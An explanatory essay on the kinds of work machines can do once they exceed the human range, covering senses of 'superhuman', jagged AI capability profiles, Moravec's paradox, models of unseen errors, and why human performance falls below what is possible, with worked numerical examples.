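# Work That Opens to Machines When They Exceed the Range of Human Performance

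## What does it mean for a machine to exceed the human range?

No person could do what a web search engine does. It scans billions of webpages to find the few that best match a query. A person who read one page a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to read a billion. A million people working eight-hour days could read a billion pages in about two days, but nobody would hire them to answer one question. Librarians and the editors of web directories did related work on a much smaller scale. Nobody was employed to read the whole web on request, so search engines did not displace anyone from that work.

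A payroll program replaces clerks who worked out wages by hand, whereas the search engine does a task that nobody did before. This distinction is central to the study of machines that exceed people, though one machine can fall on both sides of it. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) calls the replacement of people automation. He reserves the word augmentation for machines that let people do things they never could before, which he considers the larger source of value. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the computer science paper on the "Levels of AGI" scale, notes that a system better than every person could also have skills that no person has. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman (2025), an entrepreneur whose start-up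 became Google Docs, suggests that machines often outperform people because people were never very good at the task.

### Tasks, ranges and ceilings

A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a way to tell good results from bad. A job is a set of tasks. Using O*NET, a US database of occupations, Brynjolfsson counts 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, including reading mammograms and comforting worried patients.

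The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best person alive. In chess, it runs from someone who has just learned the moves to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. Stockfish, a free chess program, exceeds the human range because it plays better than Carlsen.

The performance ceiling is the best result that physics, mathematics or the available information allows, and headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. Headroom varies enormously between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, because a person can play it perfectly after a little practice. No machine can therefore be superhuman at it, according to *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Computers had reached the ceiling in checkers by 2007. In arithmetic, a machine can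 be billions of times faster than a person. Often nobody knows where the ceiling is, and experts may guess too low. According to Arbital, Go masters had estimated that they were one or two handicap stones below perfect play, but they raised this to three or four after playing against DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

A capability profile describes how well a person or machine performs on each of many skills. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, giving the same tests to an AI system and a large sample of people, and recording the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Current systems have jagged profiles, meaning that they perform well on some tasks and badly on others that people consider similar, and the *International AI Safety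 Report 2026* concludes that a single metric cannot easily capture these profiles.

A machine-only task is one that no person, and no affordable number of people, could do. "Person" here has to mean a person without the machine, because otherwise every task would fall within the human range as soon as somebody bought the machine.

It can make sense to give a task to a person even when a machine is better at it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 contracts or translate 1,000 letters, and a person can check 5 contracts or translate 5 letters. The machine gives up ten letters for every contract it checks, while the person gives up only one. Because the person gives up less, the person has the comparative advantage in contracts. This is a reason to give the person the contracts only while machine hours are scarce. If another machine hour costs next to nothing, the machine can check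 the contracts too without leaving any letters untranslated.

Economists also distinguish complements, which raise the value of another input, from substitutes, which replace it. A bulldozer complements its driver. In Brynjolfsson's example, an employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. The bulldozer also substitutes for the people who would have done the shovelling. A machine that does a machine-only task substitutes for nobody at that task, although it may draw customers away from older ways of meeting the same need, as search engines did with directories.

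### Four ways of exceeding people

A machine can beat people on quality of results, speed, or cost at scale, or by picking up signals that people cannot sense. With more time or money, people could make up for some of these advantages but not others.

In chess, machines exceed the human range by getting better results. Given the same position and the same time to think, Stockfish finds better moves than Carlsen does. Morris and colleagues give a scientific example, AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. They judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists.

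A machine can exceed the human range in speed without producing a better result. Anyone who can add and multiply single digits can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, given some weeks and no mistakes. Newman estimates that the processor in a cheap smartphone multiplies more such pairs in one second than a person could in a lifetime. When a late answer is worthless, a system that is too slow can't do the task. A self-driving car, for example, must identify a hazard in time to avoid it. Burnell and colleagues use driving to explain why they want to measure speed alongside their ten faculties. They don't include speed among the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

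A search engine's advantage is lower cost at scale. Almost anyone can judge whether one page answers one question, quite possibly better than the machine, but no one can afford to pay people for a billion such judgements. A machine can also do a task well but cost more than a person. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly solved 92% of the public set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, at about $2,900 a puzzle, while Newman could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023. A task can therefore become one that only machines can do affordably, without any gain in quality.

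Machines can also detect signals outside the human senses. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Brynjolfsson mentions X-rays. Adding people or time can't make up for a missing sense. But people can read the pictures an instrument produces from these signals, so such a machine may begin as a complement to human work, as X-ray machines did when they created the profession of radiology.

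### Four senses of "superhuman"

Even for quality alone, "better than people" has several meanings, and *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four. Let a be the correct answer to a question, c the computer's answer, hᵢ the answer of person i out of n people, and E the average over all the questions. The computer's mean squared error is E[(a − c)²]. Squaring gives large misses extra weight and treats answers that are too high the same as answers that are too low. In each sense, the computer is superhuman if its error is no larger than a certain threshold.

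Three people and a machine each guess the depths of two wells, and every guess is too deep. Person A is off by 1 metre on the first well and 5 on the second, B by 5 and 1, and C by 4 on both. The machine is off by 3 on both, so its mean squared error is 9.

| Sense | Whom the machine has to match | The bar | Bar in the example | Machine's 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 14 | passes |
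| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 11.1 | passes |
| Strong | The best single person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 13 | passes |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 1 | fails |

A's mean squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13, B's is the same, and C's is 16, so the average person scores 14 and the best single person scores 13. If the three pool their guesses, the average guess is off by 10/3 on each well, which gives a mean squared error of 11.1. If A answers only the first question and B only the second, each is off by 1, and the mean squared error to beat falls to 1.

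The super-strong bar can be read in practice as the score of a perfectly run organisation that always passes each question to the person who knows most about it. Our machine beats every member of this small group, but it would not raise such an organisation's score if it answered every question itself.

The senses do not have a single fixed order of difficulty. The medium bar is never easier than the weak one, because pooling answers cancels some of the errors. But Cunningham notes that either the medium or the strong bar can be the harder of the two. In the example, it is the medium bar. If C were replaced by somebody who is off by 1 on both wells, the strong bar would be harder, because the best single person would score 1 and the pooled guess 5.4. Even the super-strong bar is not always the hardest. If two people miss by 3 in opposite directions, their average is exactly right, while the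 best individual answer is still off by 3.

Cunningham thinks that a machine trained to imitate people can easily become superhuman in the first three senses, and he treats the fourth as the interesting question. For some tasks, though, human judgement defines the correct answer, so the performance ceiling lies inside the human range. A sentence means roughly what its readers take it to mean, so a machine can interpret it better than careless or inconsistent readers, but hardly better than the whole community of readers. Human labels can also make measurements inaccurate. If the people who labelled a test photograph overlooked a dog, a machine that correctly spots it is marked wrong.

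All four formulas compare only errors. A machine that guessed exactly as C does would score 16 and fail even the weak test. But if it could estimate the depth of a billion wells overnight for a few dollars, it would do work that no group of people could do. Superhuman accuracy makes some machine-only tasks possible, but many others do not require it.

### Why "human-level" is an ambiguous threshold

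Morris and colleagues point out that definitions of "human-level" performance leave open which tasks and which people they refer to. Researchers have chosen different comparison groups. Genewein and colleagues use the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only people who have the skill in question, so they would compare a machine's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of group can determine whether a machine counts as human-level. For example, most adults cannot play the violin, so a machine that can barely play one tune is better than the median adult but worse than nearly every violinist.

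The top of the human range is also hard to define. On the Levels of AGI scale, a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as "Exceptional" and Stockfish as "Superhuman", though they call these placements approximate. Deep Blue won its match with two wins, three draws and a loss, which is weak evidence that it could beat everyone. Newman proposes a stricter standard for exams, calling a machine superhuman if no single person on earth could do better even after careful preparation. This is Cunningham's strong sense with time to practise added. It is hard to apply because a test sample is unlikely to include the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues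 use the 99th percentile as their highest example partly because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to estimate.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that nobody has fixed a set of tasks, a way of adding up abilities or a budget of resources for the comparison. The human range also moves, because people perform better with better textbooks and computers. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. They rule this out by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. Their artificial superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with that technology.

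One way round the problem is to ask whether people can still help the machine. Arbital calls a machine "efficient" in a domain once human advice no longer improves its results, and dates this in chess to around 2016, when teams of people and programs were starting to lose to programs alone (the entry is marked as needing a better citation). Genewein and colleagues considered a similar test for general intelligence but decided against it. The test would be even harder to meet, and they thought it made it easy to overlook that people would still have to steer such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

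Brynjolfsson argues that "human-level" wrongly implies that intelligence lies on a single dimension. A 1970s pocket calculator already surpassed the cleverest person at multiplication, and a chimpanzee surpasses people at some feats of short-term memory. Arbital recommends dropping the term because anyone is unlikely to build a machine that is about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman at many of them from the start. Machine-only work begins before such a system exists. Calculators and search engines were in daily use long before anyone thought of calling a machine human-level overall.

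## How do the capability profiles of machines differ from those of people?

A machine that can solve a hard problem often lacks basic abilities that we could safely assume in a person who solved it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed in 1904 to a general factor, g. This pattern lets us judge people on little evidence. A bank that hires a mathematician as an analyst, for example, is betting that someone who can prove theorems can also learn accounting. Human skills also come in a fairly predictable order. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, points out that if a person can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem, we can safely assume that they also have common sense about time and space.

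Statistics on AI systems seem to contradict this at first. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models on a coding benchmark and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two scores have a correlation of 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between benchmarks. Other studies use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could account for many scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In a similar analysis in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

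But these figures compare models with one another, and a model that leads other models on every test can still be well ahead of people on some tests and well behind them on others. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a law exam and 10, 20 and 30 on a puzzle test, so that the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. If a typical lawyer scores 70 on the exam and a typical adult scores 95 on the puzzles, the best model beats the lawyer but fails puzzles that almost anyone can solve.

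The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, also objects that AI does not meet the two conditions that make factor analysis work for people. The structure of human abilities is stable, and psychologists spent decades putting together a varied set of tests. If every model in a sample has a skill, or every model lacks it, scores on that skill do not vary and the analysis cannot detect it. Researchers have found one, two or three factors, depending on which models and benchmarks they used. Some pairs of skills are barely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions is only 0.04.

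People have uneven profiles too. In the human scores that the Policy Lab collected, PhD-level experts correctly answer 70% to 81% of the questions from their own field in GPQA's "Diamond" subset. Skilled people from other fields answer 22% correctly, slightly worse than guessing among four options. People expect this gap, because biologists and their employers know that expertise in biology doesn't carry over to physics. Jaggedness is unevenness across tasks that look alike to people, so it depends partly on what people expect.

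### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

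Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors saw and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection removed the ones who did it badly. Large parts of the brain now handle these jobs without conscious effort, so crossing a cluttered room feels easy. Abstract reasoning is much younger, and we do it slowly with a brain that evolved mostly for other purposes. How hard a task feels therefore depends much more on how well evolution has prepared us for it than on how much computation it needs. For example, long multiplication takes very few operations, but people are bad at it despite having tens of billions of neurons.

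Recent evidence fits this account reasonably well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The paper also notes that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. We would expect this difference if evolution has prepared the child's brain for learning, but it could also arise because children learn from sight, touch and conversation as well as from words.

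Evolution cannot fully explain the paradox, however. Speech is far older than algebra and children pick it up without lessons, yet language models converse fluently. The supply of training data probably matters as well. The internet holds trillions of words but hardly any record of what a hand feels and does while it ties a shoelace. The examples are also selected, since tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, don't seem paradoxical. The paradox is more useful for explaining why people misjudge difficulty than for predicting which skill machines will gain next.

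### The experiment with consultants

Moravec compared broad faculties such as sight and reasoning. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment on office work, which found unevenness between tasks that the same person might do in one week. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper published in *Organization Science* in 2026. After a baseline test, they randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

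In one assignment, consultants developed a new product and planned its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and human graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Summaries of the experiment often give 40% for the gain in quality. Consultants who scored in the lower half of the baseline test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

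The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of answers were correct, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. The overview may have made people trust the tool more, though the scores alone can't show that.

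Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that tasks of similar difficulty for a person can fall on opposite sides of the frontier, and that users cannot tell which side a task is on. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 had a boundary of this kind and that experienced professionals could not tell where it was. It is much weaker evidence about the boundary's shape, because only one case lay outside it. The experiment also measured people working with a machine, so their trust in the machine affected the score.

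Later research suggests that the difficulty is common. Citing a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration by Vaccaro and colleagues, Margondai and colleagues conclude from past experiments that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the pooled experiments used simpler systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular pairing would perform today.

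### Measuring the profile

Two assignments can't map a whole profile. The ADeLe Team tries to map one with a method called ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"). The team defined 18 capabilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, and wrote a rubric for each to rate how much of it a question demands. It then plotted how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand. A model might, for example, answer nearly every question that needs a little reasoning and almost none that needs a lot. Whether AI can reason is disputed, and the team concludes that it can, up to a level that differs between models.

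The team can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly by matching the model's profile with the question's demands. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictions rank the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 88% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 85% on new kinds, where chance would give 50%. Much of what looks erratic is therefore predictable if the tasks are described in suitable terms, which the usual labels don't provide. The team compared the capabilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those that the questions demanded, and found no overlap for nine of the benchmarks. The team first released this work in March 2025, so it doesn't cover later models, and the team has called for an updated version.

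The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead puts people and machines on a single scale. It started from a method that researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Google DeepMind had used to estimate model capability and benchmark difficulty at the same time. The Policy Lab added groups of people as if they were models, using scores that other researchers had published.

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
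|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The Policy Lab got this sensible order only by leaving out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and simple puzzles. With all 38 included, the average person ranked above both the generalists and the experts. Benchmarks count as difficult on this scale if AI does badly on them, and average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Missing data explains part of this result. When the Policy Lab filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person, who still ranked too high. There are also few human scores, with only two in the top-performer tier, one from the best player of a location-guessing test and one from a three-time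 gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

GPT-5 was the strongest model in that data, but newer models have surpassed it. The Policy Lab listed FrontierMath, a collection of research-grade problems, among the hardest benchmarks. Teams of experts and exceptional students together solved 35% of a set of its problems in four and a half hours. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the problems differ, but the machine's lead is hard to dispute. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the average crowd worker scored 77%, while *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5%.

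Margondai and colleagues looked for areas where people still outperform machines. Machines have overtaken experts mainly on bounded, well-specified tasks that someone can grade. People kept an advantage in long projects, unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples and physical work. Which of the two performs better can depend on the time allowed. In one comparison on research engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

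Some of these advantages have shrunk since. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. That success rate is low for work that nobody checks. Margondai and colleagues cite Toby Ord's calculation that tasks must be about a quarter as long for a success rate of 80%. Of the gaps they list, the robots' 12% on household tasks is the hardest to attribute merely to the limitations of last year's models. Together, the results show that the strongest models of late 2026 outperform nearly everyone on competition-style mathematics and science questions but are much worse than an ordinary adult at household tasks.

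### The argument from the weakest skill

If machines went on improving until they matched people at every skill, they would probably be far better at most of them. Grace's *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) explains that skills develop at different rates, so by the time the slowest one reaches human level, the others have long since passed it. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) likewise notes that "superhuman" may be a better word for the first such system. Genewein and colleagues base their expectation about the first system to reach the human median on the same unevenness.

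Suppose a machine's five skills score 40, 80, 100, 150 and 300 on a scale where human level is 100. The weakest has to grow by a factor of 2.5 to reach human level. If the others grow in proportion, they end up at 200, 250, 375 and 750. But developers may concentrate on the weak skills, so proportional growth is only one possible assumption.

| How the skills grow | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
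| Starting point | 40 | 80 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| All in proportion | 100 | 200 | 250 | 375 | 750 |
| B to E at half of A's growth rate | 100 | 126 | 158 | 237 | 474 |
| All by the same number of points | 100 | 140 | 160 | 210 | 360 |
| Only skills below 100, up to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 300 |

Two skills remain well above human level even on the assumption least favourable to the argument. A machine will be far ahead of people at some skills if it just keeps the abilities it already has, but it will be far ahead at most skills only if its strong skills keep growing while developers repair the weak ones.

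There is evidence on both sides of that assumption. Margondai and colleagues observe that the human advantage has been shrinking benchmark by benchmark, as it would if developers worked on whatever machines did badly. But the correlations between benchmarks suggest that whatever improves one skill often improves others, though not necessarily at the same rate. Across the 34 models in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, a coding score ten points higher goes with a science score only about five points higher, although percentages near 100 have little room to rise. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep improving a strong skill that customers already pay for.

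The result also depends on how finely one divides the skills. If one adds a sixth skill at 20, every skill has to grow fivefold under proportional growth, which takes the strongest to 1,500. Lengthening the list until it includes a very weak skill can therefore make the conclusion more dramatic. The multiples are also hard to interpret for some skills. "Seven and a half times human level" has a clear meaning for calculations per second but no obvious one for tact. Where people are already close to the best possible performance, a machine cannot far exceed them.

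A machine can also beat people at a whole task without matching them at every part of it. The first chess programs to defeat grandmasters probably evaluated positions less accurately than their opponents, but they made up for it by searching far more moves. Go programs still had blind spots after they surpassed the best professionals. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest programs by slowly encircling its stones, a plan that a competent human opponent would have noticed. A machine's weakest skill therefore delays a machine-only task only if the task depends on that skill.

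### Errors that users cannot see

Whether to use a jagged machine depends partly on what the user knows about it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, assumes that users know how good an AI is on average but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. He gives the example of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres underfoot should therefore stay off, even though the bridge's average span is only 5 metres.

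In the formal model, tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one point to the next. The true answers follow a random path between those points, so the estimate can be off. For a task x between neighbouring points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

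The error is zero at the points where the AI has the answer and largest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2, it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. Two tasks can therefore look alike and still differ greatly in error, because one is near such a point and the other is in the middle of a gap. The user sees only the answer, which sounds equally confident in both cases.

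Let λ be the average number of correct points per unit of length. If the points are scattered at random, the average gap length is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The average squared error within a gap is a sixth of its length, so the average over all tasks is 1/(3λ). The average error on a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight would be half that, or 1/(6λ).

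Gans sets the value of using the AI for a task at 1 − σ²(x)/q, compared with 0 for not using it. σ²(x) is the AI's error on the task, and q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when stakes are low or checking is easy. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ). With one correct point per unit of length (λ = 1), the average error is 1/3, so a user with a tolerance of 0.25 would lose a third of a unit per task on average and should not adopt the AI. If that user could see the error in advance and used the same AI only where the error was small enough, they would gain about 0.26 per task on average under Gans's formula.

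This difficulty remains as models improve. Doubling the number of supports under the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every span becomes safer, and the walker in the example would now cross, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans. This may be why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. A small improvement has no value for a user below the adoption threshold, because they still don't use the AI, but showing them where it is reliable would have value immediately.

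Learning from experience which tasks an AI does well is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once, according to Gans. Asking the AI how confident it is may not help much either. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. Employers have less of this problem with people, because human skills come in a familiar order, so a few good answers reveal a lot about a person's other skills.

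Gans's model places the gaps at random, but ADeLe's predictions suggest that many real failures depend on what a task demands. If users could learn those demands, they could predict failures better than Gans assumes. In Gans's model, a better AI model also has more correct points but the same pattern of gaps, although developers can fill the largest gaps first. Gans calls this improving "regularity" and treats it separately from scale.

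The adoption rule still helps explain which new work a jagged machine can do first. A search engine can return many bad results and remain useful, because a person can judge a page in seconds and try the next one. When no person can do a task, nobody can check the machine's answer by redoing the work. If there is no easier way to check and a mistake would be serious, q is low, and the machine may go unused even if it is better on average than any alternative.

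## Why might the best human performance be far below what is possible?

A machine can do much better than the best person only where there is a large gap between the best human performance and what is possible, and for most kinds of work nobody has measured that gap. Newman expects it to be large in general, because human brains did not evolve for the jobs people now do.

### The argument from evolution

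Newman notes that cheap devices such as a power drill, a quadcopter and a small fridge do things that no human body can do. Evolution never equipped us for drilling, flying or cooling, though physics doesn't make them especially difficult. Newman thinks the same applies to the brain. The brain runs on a fraction of a laptop's power and can learn anything from fine motor skills to trigonometry, but our ancestors did not survive by multiplying large numbers or passing bar exams. They did benefit from making simple tools and managing complicated social lives, but Newman doubts that these skills have much in common with scientific research.

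Even where natural selection favours a skill, flesh and bone limit how far it can develop. Cheetahs evolved to run fast, but a racing car is faster. AI Impacts (2022) adds that brains evolved when energy was scarce and childbirth limited head size, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

Newman concludes that machines usually overtake people by using methods that would not suit a brain. Chess programs, for example, win by searching far more moves than a person could. He thinks language models similarly do well in exams by memorising huge numbers of facts and working quickly through thousands of reasoning steps, which makes up for judgement that is not obviously better than an expert's. He therefore expects AI to struggle most with the tasks that brains do best, which he acknowledges is close to Moravec's paradox.

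The argument from evolution is a good reason to doubt that people have reached the ceiling on a typical modern task, but it doesn't show how far below the ceiling they are. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, though evolution did not prepare them for that either. Employers also build jobs out of things that people can do tolerably well, so existing work probably suits human brains better than most of the work one could imagine. Newman also takes the achievements of people like Einstein as a sign that greater ones are possible. Einstein's work shows that ordinary physicists were below the ceiling, but not that Einstein was far below it himself.

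### What limits human performance

Brain signals are slow. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in a comparison summarised by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and quoted by AI Impacts, puts the top firing rate of neurons at a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many. This does not mean that computers think ten million times faster, because a neuron firing and a chip cycle do different amounts of work. Light in an optical link also travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal. If a neuron fires at most 200 times a second, a decision that takes half a second can involve a chain of only about 100 firings. The brain makes up for this by running billions of neurons at once, which works well for recognising a face, where it can process many clues in parallel, but badly for long calculations in which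 each step needs the result of the one before.

Working memory, which holds what we are thinking about at the moment, is small. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four in 2001. To work out 47 × 86 in your head, you have to remember that 40 × 86 is 3,440 while you work out that 7 × 86 is 602, then add the two to get 4,042. With two more digits in each number, most people need paper. Experts partly get around the limit by treating a familiar group as one item, as a chess master does with a common arrangement of pieces, but this only helps with material they know well.

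People also need years to learn a skill. Newman mentions that Magnus Carlsen became a grandmaster at 13, after less than four years of serious instruction, and almost nobody learns chess faster. Slow learning also limits the breadth of a person's knowledge. In the ImageNet challenge, a computer had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, people made errors on 5.1% of the images, and a Microsoft program first did better in February 2015, with 4.94%. People mostly confused similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or didn't know that the right category existed. The program made errors on images that required context or abstract understanding.

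Fatigue lowers human performance more in some tasks than in others. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people became less persuasive over a series of back-to-back conversations. A tireless machine probably has the largest advantage where people have to watch for something that rarely happens.

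Finally, people are inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same cases. The premiums two underwriters set for the same case typically differed by 55%, several times what the company's executives had expected. The same person's judgment also varies from day to day. The book cites a study in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

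Inconsistency can add more error than a systematic mistake. A person's mean squared error is the square of their average error plus the variance of their errors. Suppose an estimator's predictions of how long repairs will take are right on average, but her errors have a standard deviation of 5 days. Her mean squared error is 0² + 5² = 25. A crude formula whose estimates are always 4 days too high has a mean squared error of 4² + 0 = 16, so it beats her even though it is never right. If four such estimators work independently and average their answers, their mean squared error falls to 25/4 = 6.25, which is lower than the formula's, but the company then has to pay four people for each estimate.

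### Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers

Arithmetic combines several of these weaknesses. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two 1,000-digit numbers require a million digit products. At one product a second, a person needs about 278 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks, for the multiplication alone. Adding up the 1,000 rows takes roughly another million steps, which doubles the time to about 556 hours.

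The answer would almost certainly be wrong. If the person gets a fraction e of the products wrong, the chance of getting all million right is (1 − e)^1,000,000. One mistake in 10,000 would be excellent for a human, but it would leave about 100 wrong products. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, the person would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million.

We can use these figures to check Newman's estimate that a cheap phone multiplies more such pairs in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would finish about 144 multiplications. A modern phone processor handles about 19 digits at a time, so it can split each number into 53 blocks and multiply a pair with 53 × 53 = 2,809 block products. If it does a billion of these a second, it multiplies about 350,000 pairs each second, some 2,400 times the person's lifetime total.

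People did long multiplication for centuries without noticing that there was a better method. In 1960 the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found that one can split each number in half and use three smaller multiplications instead of four. Repeating this on the halves, and on their halves, cuts the million digit products to about 59,000. At one a second, those would take 16 hours, though the method also requires hundreds of thousands of additions and much more bookkeeping.

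### How large is the gap in chess?

In chess the gap is much smaller. Newman notes that Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips for its narrow win over Kasparov, and that even today's best programs can't compress a lifetime of human chess into a second. In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, he adds that computers with vast time to analyse the opening mostly choose moves people have played for decades, and claims that a computer could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen.

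Chess players call a handicap of this kind "odds". A player who starts with an extra knight, rook or queen should win with perfect play. A grandmaster who fails to win from such a position has therefore made errors, so these games are some evidence of how far people fall short of perfect play.

Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, to play with pieces missing. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers train Leela's networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games, usually against programs that imitate human players. When searching for a move, the program also assumes that its opponent will keep making human mistakes, and it looks for moves that people are likely to miss.

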